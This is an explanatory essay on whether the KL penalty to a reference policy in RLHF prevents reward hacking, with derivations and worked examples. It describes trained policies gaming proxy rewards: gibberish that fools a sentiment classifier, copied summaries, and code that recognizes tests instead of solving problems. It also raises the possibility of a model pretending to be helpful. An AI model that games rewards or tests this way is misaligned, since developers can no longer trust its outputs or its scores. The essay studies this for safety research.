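# What the KL penalty to a reference policy does to prevent reward hacking

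## The KL penalty in reinforcement learning from feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and produces text by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. In RLHF, developers collect human judgments of responses, train a second model to predict those judgments, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score well under the second model. They usually also subtract a penalty that grows as the language model's probabilities move away from those of a fixed earlier model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Lambert reports in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that most RLHF implementations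 use a KL penalty as of 2026.

The usual argument for the penalty is that the predicted judgments contain errors, and a model trained hard enough against those judgments will learn to exploit the errors. Keeping the model near its starting point is supposed to prevent this, but researchers dispute whether it does.

### Training on a score

The second model, the reward model, learns from comparisons, since people struggle to grade a single response consistently but can say which of several is best. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. They showed labelers a post $x$ with two summaries and asked which was better. Their reward model takes $x$ and a summary $y$ and outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. If $y_w$ is the summary the labeler chose and $y_l$ the other one, training minimizes

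$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in score into a predicted probability that the labeler picks $y_w$. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when $y_w$ scores 2 points higher. The loss depends only on differences in score, so the zero point is arbitrary.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model in training, now called the policy, writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. An update then raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. This cycle repeats many times. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran two million episodes against reward models trained on at most 60,000 human labels.

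Because the policy is optimized so heavily against a score based on so little data, it matters that the score is only a proxy reward. The developers want the true reward, which nobody can compute directly. In experiments, researchers substitute fresh human labels, a stronger judge or a known answer, and often call the substitute the gold reward. Part of the gap between proxy and true reward lies between the reward model and the labelers. Stiennon and colleagues tested edits that made summaries both better and shorter. People preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, so length itself was earning reward. Another part of the gap lies between the labelers and the developers, because labelers in a hurry judge by whatever is quick to check. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with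 a program, such as a test of whether the final answer to a math problem is right, and the program's result is then the proxy.

Reward hacking means increasing the proxy reward in ways that do not increase, or that reduce, the true reward. Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model to continue excerpts from novels. The reward came from a classifier, trained on Amazon reviews, that estimated how positive the text was. Without a KL penalty, the policy continued unrelated excerpts with the same string, "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier's average score was about +8.0, which corresponds to 99.97% confidence that the text is positive. When they added a bonus for entropy (randomness in the output), the policy produced different gibberish.

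### The objective and the direction of the divergence

With the penalty, training maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen model that is usually the one training started from. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single prompt, the divergence is

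$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of how many times more probable the policy makes each response than the reference does. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Because the average is over responses the policy already generates during training, developers can apply the penalty to each response separately and train on the adjusted reward $r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, as both OpenAI teams did.

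$\beta$ is the amount of reward a response loses for each nat by which the policy raises its log-probability above the reference's. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward to have a standard deviation of 1 over the reference's responses, and used $\beta = 0.1$ for summaries of news articles. With these settings, a summary loses one standard deviation of reward if it is 22,000 times (10 nats) more probable under the policy than under the reference. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a 75-token summary reaches about 10 nats if each token is 14% more probable than under the reference.

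A two-response example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the reference gives response A with probability 0.9 and response B with probability 0.1, and the trained policy gives each with probability 0.5. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

A's term is negative because the policy gives A less often than the reference does, but B's term is positive and larger in size. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.051. Moving 0.4 of the probability from A to B is therefore better than staying at the reference policy whenever B scores at least 0.13 higher than A.

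KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping the two distributions in this example gives a different value, 0.37 nats. The direction in the RLHF objective, often called reverse KL, averages over the policy's outputs. As Lambert explains, it penalizes the policy heavily for putting substantial probability on something to which the reference gives little. A policy that always gives a response with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference has a divergence of $\log 10^6$, or 13.8 nats. Dropping responses adds much less. If the reference splits its probability evenly between A and B, and the policy stops giving B, then B's term is zero and the total divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, because B's probability has to go to A. In the other direction the divergence would be infinite. More generally, a policy that drops 90% of what the reference would have written, and keeps the remaining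 tenth in its old proportions, has a divergence of only $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats.

The KL penalty has no term for quality. The gibberish about sounds flowing easily incurs a large penalty because the starting model would almost never write it. A trick that the starting model already uses occasionally incurs only a small penalty, even if the trained model uses it all the time.

### Two anchors

Most experiments on the KL penalty train the policy with one of two algorithms, and both involve a second comparison between policies that is easy to mistake for the penalty.

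*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. In PPO, the current policy generates a batch of data. A learned value function estimates the expected reward at each point, and the advantage of an action, here a token, is how much better it turned out than that estimate. PPO then takes several passes of gradient steps over the same batch. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that generated the batch, so PPO tracks the ratio between each token's current probability and its probability when the batch was generated. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. After the update, the new policy generates a fresh batch and every ratio starts again at 1.

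*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps the clipping but drops the value function, saving the memory that another large network would take. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each one's advantage from its reward relative to the others in the group. It also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss.

The GRPO objective therefore contains two older policies. Clipping compares the policy with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the recent policy that produced the current batch, while the KL penalty compares it with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which stays fixed. In the formulation of *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), training starts at the reference, so the two are identical for the first batch and differ afterward. If a token in some context becomes 10% more probable with every batch, each change is within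 the clipping range, yet after 50 batches the token is about 117 times more probable than at the start. Clipping does not measure this total change, but the KL penalty does, adding 4.8 nats each time the token appears.

The term "KL penalty" adds to the confusion. Schulman and colleagues also tried a version of PPO with a "KL penalty" in place of clipping, but they measured it from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)$. It did somewhat worse than clipping: on seven simulated robot tasks, its best setting had a normalized score of 0.74, against 0.82. Recent work can cause the same confusion. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) compares a new method with a GRPO baseline whose KL term is measured against the policy that generated the batch, and notes that the DeepSeekMath setup used a reference policy instead. Without the KL term, that baseline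 collapsed when rewards were sparse. This is evidence that a KL penalty to the recent policy can stabilize training when the algorithm reuses a batch several times, but it doesn't show whether a KL penalty to the starting model prevents reward hacking.

### Where the penalty came from

The penalty is older than RLHF for language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, took it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward but is penalized for deviating from a prior policy. They trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs, froze a copy as the prior, and then trained the network further on rewards for obeying rules of melody. They did not trust the rules as a full measure of good music, so they used the penalty to retain what the network had learned from real songs and to keep its output varied. When they trained the network on the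 rules alone, its notes ended up with an average probability of about 0.026 under the frozen copy, which is what random choice among the 38 possible actions would give. Listeners rated the melodies of all three variants that used the frozen copy above those of the original network. But they did not hear melodies from the rules-only run, so the ratings don't show how much of the improvement came from the prior and how much from the rules.

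In an early example of reward hacking from the same paper, Jaques and colleagues trained a network to write chemical formulas for drug-like molecules and saw that it could exploit the reward by repeating "N" or writing long chains of carbon. They added explicit penalties to the reward for formulas that were too short or had too many carbons in a row. Even with these penalties and the prior in place, the network favored simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and a standard measure of drug-likeness that was part of the reward fell from 0.678 to 0.417. One cause, according to the paper, was that carbon was highly likely under the frozen network. This direction of KL puts little penalty on shortcuts that the reference already favors.

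Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and gave three reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. In the tasks where labelers judged only the style of a continuation, it also defined part of the task, because nothing else rewarded coherence or staying on topic.

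A bug accidentally demonstrated that last reason. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally produce incoherent text, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training still pulled the policy toward natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, and with the reward reversed, the policy learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt. The penalty kept the text fluent but did not stop the policy from optimizing the reversed reward.

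In the same paper's summarization experiments, the policies learned to copy even with the penalty on throughout. They copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a fast way to confirm accuracy. Copying did make the summaries accurate (26 of 30 for Reddit and 29 of 30 for news, by the researchers' own count), so it was not purely a hack. But the researchers had wanted the model to learn a different notion of quality, and the penalty did not stop the copying, which the starting model already did some of the time.

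Stiennon and colleagues kept two of the three reasons for the penalty. They said it encourages exploration and deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and that it keeps the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. Using an earlier reward model, they trained policies with PPO at different penalty strengths $\beta$ and had labelers compare the results with human-written summaries. Under light optimization the summaries improved. As the policies moved further from the reference, labelers' preferences fell behind the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two were anti-correlated. This pattern, in which true reward rises and then falls while proxy reward keeps rising, is called over-optimization. The policies furthest from the reference wrote long, strange summaries. Two of these, about unrelated posts, contained the phrase "stubbornly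 postponees", though they still conveyed the rough gist.

### What the penalty might be doing

That experiment shows that a policy behaves badly once it moves far enough from the reference, and that a strong penalty keeps it close. It doesn't show how the penalty helps or whether something simpler would work as well. Two years later, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) still wrote in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that "the motivation for KL penalty is not widely understood". They argue that the reference is a prior over text and the reward is evidence, so training approximates a Bayesian update. They also point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect. If the penalty's main purpose is to prevent this, protection against reward hacking is at most a side effect.

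A different account, based on the reward model's training data, treats the penalty as defining a trust region, a set of policies close enough to the reference for the reward model's scores to remain reliable. Only this account implies that the penalty would give real protection against reward hacking, and it assumes that the reward model's errors are small wherever the KL divergence is small.

A more deflationary account holds that the penalty only slows the policy down, so that training ends before over-optimization sets in, and that stopping earlier would have had the same effect. Plotting the frontier, the best true reward reached at each KL divergence from the reference, can test this. If the account is right, runs with different values of $\beta$ trace the same curve and stop at different points along it. If the penalty also steers the policy toward better responses, it should raise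 the true reward reached at a given KL divergence.

Skeptics argue that a policy can have a small KL divergence from the reference policy and still do badly on the true reward. If so, the penalty is a weak safeguard even when it works as designed.

Others hold that clipping makes the penalty unnecessary, at least for some rewards. In *Lecture 10* (2026), Lambert observes that many recipes for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) have dropped the KL penalty, and that developers training models to use tools now worry more about drift from the policy that generated the batch than about drift from the starting model. Lambert attributes this to verifiable rewards being much less prone to over-optimization than reward models.

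## The penalty as a Bayesian prior

Korbak and colleagues start with the policy that perfect training would produce. The objective with the penalty has exactly one best policy, and its formula has the same form as Bayes' theorem, with the reference policy as the prior. In a blog version of their paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, they conclude that KL penalties "aren't a hack; they have a principled justification". The mathematics is correct, but a small example shows that it often doesn't amount to protection against reward hacking.

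### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, left out of the notation, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ takes care of the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, as in the appendix to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026). At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

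$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\log\pi(y)$ gives $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every response. Exponentiating, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

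The best policy therefore multiplies the reference's probability for each response by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A response that the reference never gives still has zero probability, however high its reward.

A zero derivative only identifies a candidate. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves an identity that settles the matter. Taking the log of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log Z + \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$. If we substitute this for the reward in $J$, the reference terms cancel and leave

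$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match. So $\pi^*$ is the unique maximum. The identity also covers policies that a particular network can represent: among those, the one with the highest $J$ is the one with the smallest KL divergence from $\pi^*$. Maximizing penalized reward and minimizing the divergence from this target are the same problem. (The divergence in the identity is not the penalty. The penalty measures distance from the reference, while this one measures distance from the target.)

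### Reference as prior, reward as evidence

Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the formula for $\pi^*$, the reference policy is the prior, and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ takes the place of the probability of the evidence.

To make that term a probability, Korbak and colleagues use control as inference, a framework for treating decision problems as statistical inference. Levine (2018) set it out in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. They add a binary variable $O$, for "optimal", and define $p(O=1\mid y) = e^{r(y)/\beta}$. A probability can't exceed 1, so this requires rewards of zero or less. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that any bounded reward can be shifted to meet that condition without changing the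 optimal policy, since the shift cancels when we divide by $Z$. Conditioning the reference on $O=1$ then gives exactly $\pi^*$. The probability of $O=1$ under the reference is $Z$, and dividing the identity above by $\beta$ shows that $J(\pi)/\beta$ is a lower bound on $\log Z$. Variational inference, a standard statistical method, approximates a posterior by raising such a bound, and this is the sense in which Korbak and colleagues equate RLHF with Bayesian updating.

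In some cases the Bayesian reading is quite literal. Suppose the reward is the log of a classifier's probability that a response is inoffensive, and $\beta = 1$. The update then weights each response's probability under the reference policy by the classifier's probability, which might be 0.9 for one response and 0.3 for another. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the resulting policy writes what the reference would write given that the text is inoffensive.

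The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the evidence counts. At $\beta = 0.5$, each factor is squared, which is the update Bayes' theorem gives when two independent classifiers return the same verdict. At $\beta = 0.1$, each factor is raised to the tenth power, as if ten independent classifiers had agreed. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, describe training with no penalty as an infinite update that treats the observation as "absolute truth".

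The result is a collapse onto top-scoring responses. The blog post gives the example of a model trained to produce text containing the word "Paris". One mention earned the full reward and further mentions earned nothing, yet the model's outputs had very little variety and mentioned Paris as often as possible. Dymetman points out that with a pass-or-fail reward like this one, every policy that always passes gets the same expected reward, whether it repeats one sentence or writes thousands of different ones. The penalty breaks the tie in favor of the policy closest to the reference. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\pi^*$ approaches the reference restricted to passing responses, which keeps all the variety among those responses.

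Korbak and colleagues also argue that RLHF works because it matches a target distribution, and that maximizing reward is incidental. They point out that maximizing reward without the penalty degrades the text, while Generative Distributional Control gets results comparable to RLHF's even though it is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. That method fits a model to a similar target distribution but minimizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

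One commenter on the blog post disputed that collapse is a problem, arguing that a model should often converge on the single response that looks best, and that developers who want variety should reward it. The commenter wrote that staying near the distribution of web text "feels like more of a hack". Another commenter responded with an argument that, unlike the one about collapse, is relevant to reward hacking. This commenter argued that developers may never learn to give good feedback on hard questions, such as whether a model is telling the truth, and that staying close to existing data would then guard against optimizing bad feedback.

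### Exact updating on a bad score

Suppose the reference policy gives three kinds of response to a prompt: a good answer with probability 0.30, a useless one with probability 0.69, and an exploit of the reward model with probability 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 3, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1, so the reward model is wrong only about the exploit.

At $\beta = 1$, the three weights are $0.30\,e^{1} = 0.82$, $0.69\,e^{0} = 0.69$ and $0.01\,e^{3} = 0.20$. They sum to 1.71, so the exploit's probability is $0.20/1.71$, or about 0.12. The same calculation at other values of $\beta$ gives:

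| $\beta$ | Good | Plain | Exploit | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 2.06 | −0.26 | 2.19 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 4.61 |

Proxy reward rises all the way down the table. True reward rises at first, because the update moves probability from plain answers to good ones. It peaks at about 0.38 near $\beta = 1.35$ and then falls, and below roughly $\beta = 0.8$ the policy is worse than the reference. This over-optimization occurs without training noise, limits on the network or failure to find the optimum, since each row is an exact Bayesian update on wrong evidence. If the reward model had given the exploit its true score of −1, true reward at $\beta = 0.5$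 would have been 0.76 and would have kept rising as $\beta$ fell.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways alignment can fail. The target distribution can be wrong, or the model can approximate it badly. The failure in the table is the first kind, so neither a better training method nor replacing training altogether would fix it. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) draw samples that approximate $\pi^*$ from a model whose weights they can't change. They run several attempts at a task in parallel, use a second, trained model to estimate how much more reward each attempt will earn, and periodically drop weak attempts and duplicate strong ones. On three benchmarks for AI agents, this beat prompting methods and, given enough computation, GRPO. That is good evidence that $\pi^*$ is a useful target when the reward is sound. But in the example above, a sampler that matched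 $\pi^*$ exactly would still produce the exploit 58% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$.

The problem is that $\beta$ scales all scores by the same factor, so it can't be adjusted to trust the reward model on the first two responses and doubt it on the third. Someone who suspected the reward model of making mistakes would ask how often a bad response gets a score of 3, and might well treat an extreme score on an unusual response as a warning. The formula can't account for this because its prior is a distribution over responses, not over what the true reward might be. Counting one verdict as ten makes the problem worse, because any mistake in that verdict is repeated in all ten copies, whereas ten independent classifiers probably wouldn't all make the same mistake.

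Researchers in reinforcement learning have criticized the underlying framework on related grounds. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, identify a "key shortcoming" in it, since an agent that doesn't yet know its environment has to consider what its actions will teach it. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) argues that exponentiated reward isn't valid inference about which actions are optimal, and that algorithms built on it fail even on very simple problems. Both criticisms concern exploration, which isn't the issue in the three-response example. But the example has the same gap, because its evidence term is defined so that the algebra works rather than derived from a model of how scores relate to quality.

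### Responses with equal scores keep their odds

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes $Z$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the result to work out which responses the best policy favors:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

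In the three-response example, the exploit starts out 30 times rarer than the good answer, a disadvantage of 3.4 nats. Its two-point advantage in proxy reward is worth $2/\beta$ nats, so it becomes the more common of the two once $\beta$ drops below 0.59. If the reference had made the exploit another 100 times rarer, the crossover would have come at $\beta = 0.25$. The protection from rarity grows only logarithmically, while a smaller $\beta$ multiplies the whole difference in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference and differ by 0.1 in reward. At $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as a commonly used value, the best policy makes the better-scoring one more than $10^{43}$ times as likely. Their title directly challenges the claim that the penalty preserves variety. Both sides use the same formula, and which is right in a given case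 depends mostly on $\beta$ and the spread of the rewards.

When two responses have the same proxy reward, the last term is zero and $\beta$ drops out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

Suppose a model that writes code earns 1 if the code passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. The reference policy solves the problem honestly 20% of the time, writes code that merely recognizes the tests 5% of the time, and fails the other 75%. One in five of its passing programs is therefore a hack, and that share is the same under the optimal policy whether $\beta$ is 10 or 0.001. As $\beta$ approaches zero, failures disappear, honest solutions rise to 80% of all responses, and hacks rise to 20%. Hacks are then four times as common as under the reference, although the KL divergence from it is only $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats.

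The penalty preserves the reference policy's mix of honest and exploiting answers wherever both receive the same reward. This gives some protection, because without the penalty the objective rates a policy that always hacks the tests as highly as one that always solves the problem. But the penalty does not reduce the share of hacks in that mix, and strengthening it only leaves more answers that fail the tests.

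The same holds for a reward model that scores a sound argument and a persuasive but unsound one equally. Hubinger and colleagues raise a more worrying case. Fine-tuning a model on a reward for helpfulness might amount to conditioning it on "This is a very helpful AI" or on "This is an AI pretending to be helpful", and both could earn the same reward. If they do, their relative probability under the formula depends only on the prior.

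The result suggests a remedy for overrated responses. If developers cap the proxy reward in the three-response example at 1, the exploit and the good answer receive the same reward, so the exploit stays 30 times rarer at every $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the exploit's probability is then 0.025, and mean true reward is 0.72 instead of −0.26. Hubinger and colleagues recommend bounded rewards because a bound limits how large an update can be. The cap works this well here because it equals the score of an honest good answer, which developers would have to know or guess.

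### Whether training gets there

Everything so far concerns the optimum, $\pi^*$. Training starts at the reference policy and takes a limited number of gradient steps on sampled responses. According to Dymetman, the result may be far from $\pi^*$ either because the network cannot represent it or because the optimizer does not find it.

He demonstrates the first with a model small enough to compute exactly. It writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences pass. The policy has access only to the previous token, so it cannot use the first token when it writes the last. The target, which is the reference restricted to passing sequences, gives about 49% of its probability to the six in which the middle token differs from the other two. At $\beta = 0.2$, the trained policy instead put 97% on the three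 sequences that repeat one token, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on a single sequence. Other policies with the same restriction were much closer to the target, but they passed less often, and at small $\beta$ the objective gives passing far more weight than variety.

Dymetman then let the policy look at both earlier tokens, which made the target reachable. Training from the reference at small $\beta$ still collapsed, though starting from a solution at moderate $\beta$ reduced the problem substantially. Large language models are much more flexible than either toy, so the exact percentages mean little. The second result is harder to dismiss, because the policy could have matched the formula and gradient ascent still missed it. In the coding example, a policy that collapses onto a few passing programs won't necessarily keep the share of hacks at one in five. If hacks are easier to produce reliably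 than honest solutions, the collapse would probably favor them, but the toy has no hacks and can't confirm this. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) measured departures from the equal-odds result in both directions in a small transformer trained on multiplication.

There is similar evidence from larger models. Hubinger and colleagues observe that models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning often settle on one rewarded way of responding and stop exploring others that may be equally good. An exact Bayesian update would not do this. They take this as a sign that such models may also differ from the Bayesian ideal in less visible ways.

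Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that the Bayesian account does not explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in RLHF experiments by Bai and colleagues. The formula partly explains this. If rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best policy at a given $\beta$ has a mean reward $\sigma^2/\beta$ higher than the reference's and a divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain in reward is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. But this relationship describes optimal policies at different values of $\beta$, whereas Bai and colleagues tracked reward during training.

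They also concede that their account is little help in choosing $\beta$. For pass-or-fail rewards, Dymetman shows why no single standard value works in every case. Getting 90% of responses to pass requires $\beta = 0.23$ if the reference passes 10% of the time and $\beta = 0.45$ if it passes half the time.

### What the prior contains

Even if training reached $\pi^*$, the protection would depend on which exploits the reference makes rare. Gibberish is the favorable case because the reference seldom produces it. Suppose the reference produces a class of nonsense one time in a million. At $\beta = 0.1$, the nonsense must score about 1.4 points higher than ordinary responses before $\pi^*$ gives it equal probability. On the scale Ziegler and colleagues used, that is 1.4 standard deviations, so the prior will keep the policy from exploiting mild overrating but not the extreme scores that an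 adversarial string can get.

The prior does much less to prevent behavior that the reference policy already shows, such as the copying in Ziegler and colleagues' summaries or the carbon-heavy molecules in Jaques and colleagues' chemistry experiment, because under the formula a small reward advantage can make such behavior dominant. A broader objection is that a reference trained to imitate people rules out too little, since people do many things developers would not want a model to do.

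The reference policy is also what RLHF is supposed to correct. Korbak and colleagues open their paper by noting that language models pick up offensive content, bias and dishonesty from their training text. Only the reward term in the objective can reduce these, and only where they receive a lower reward than the alternatives. If a falsehood and a true statement receive the same reward, exact Bayesian updating leaves their relative probability as it was in the pretrained model.

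## The penalty as a trust region around the reward model's data

The trust-region account, unlike the Bayesian one, starts from the possibility that the reward model's scores may be wrong. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes over-optimization as the policy drifting away from the kind of response that the labels cover, to responses that the reward model scores inaccurately. If the labeled responses came from the reference policy, a policy that stays near the reference should keep getting reliable scores.

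### An older trust region

The term "trust region" comes from an earlier use in reinforcement learning. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, caps the KL divergence between the updated policy and the policy that generated the current batch. PPO's clipping serves a similar purpose with less computation. In both methods, the advantage estimates can become unreliable as the updated policy moves away from the one that generated the batch. Training re-estimates the advantages with each new batch, so the trust region moves with the policy.

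The KL penalty protects a different estimate, the reward model's score. Sampling new responses doesn't make that score more accurate, because the same reward model scores them. New labels can improve it, and Huang and colleagues point out that methods that keep collecting feedback during training suffer less from over-optimization. Without new labels, the trust region has to stay around the data the reward model was trained on.

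Strictly speaking, the region should be centered on the reward model's training responses, which may not come from the reference policy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the gap between the objective under the learned reward and under the true reward. The bound combines the reward model's error on its training responses with a coefficient that grows as the policy's responses move away from them. If developers reuse a reward model trained on another model's responses, the reference policy may itself lie outside the region.

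### From penalty to limit

A trust region is a limit, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \rho$, whereas RLHF subtracts a penalty. A Lagrange multiplier connects the two. To maximize mean proxy reward under the limit, we look for the best policy under

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \rho\big).$$

The term $\beta\rho$ does not depend on the policy, so for a fixed $\beta$ this is the RLHF objective. Suppose its best policy has a KL divergence of $k$. No policy with a divergence of $k$ or less can have a higher mean reward, because its penalized objective would be higher too. The best policy under the penalty is therefore also best under the limit $\rho = k$. Conversely, the best policy's divergence falls continuously as $\beta$ rises, so any limit tight enough to change which policy is best corresponds to some value of $\beta$.

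At the optimum, $\beta$ is the extra mean proxy reward that one more nat of divergence would allow. In the three-response example from the previous section, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 raised the divergence from 0.30 to 2.19 nats and mean proxy reward from 0.83 to 2.06. That is a gain of 0.65 points per nat, which lies between the two values of $\beta$.

In practice, a fixed penalty differs from a hard limit because a fixed $\beta$ does not fix the size of the region. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$. If the policy discovers an exploit with an extreme score, a hard limit keeps it within the same distance of the reference, while a fixed penalty lets it move further. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this in some runs by adjusting $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target. Both the penalty and the limit constrain only the average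 divergence over prompts, so a policy can move far from the reference on a few prompts if it stays close on the rest.

### What closeness buys

Let $\epsilon(y) = r(y) - r_{\text{true}}(y)$ be the amount by which the proxy overrates a response. The identity from the previous section, $J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, holds for any function in place of the reward. If we substitute $\epsilon$ for the reward, write $1/\lambda$ for $\beta$ and drop the last term, which is never positive, we get

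$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\epsilon] \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda\epsilon}\big]}{\lambda}.$$

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. It holds for every positive $\lambda$, so we can choose the value that gives the smallest bound. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies it to the absolute error and concludes that divergence from the reference is a sensible measure of how much to doubt the reward model.

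Suppose the errors average zero under the reference and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. (The zero average costs nothing, since overrating every response equally does not mislead training.) The log term is then at most $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$, and the bound becomes $\mathrm{KL}/\lambda + \lambda\sigma^2/2$. It is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, which gives

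$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\epsilon] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

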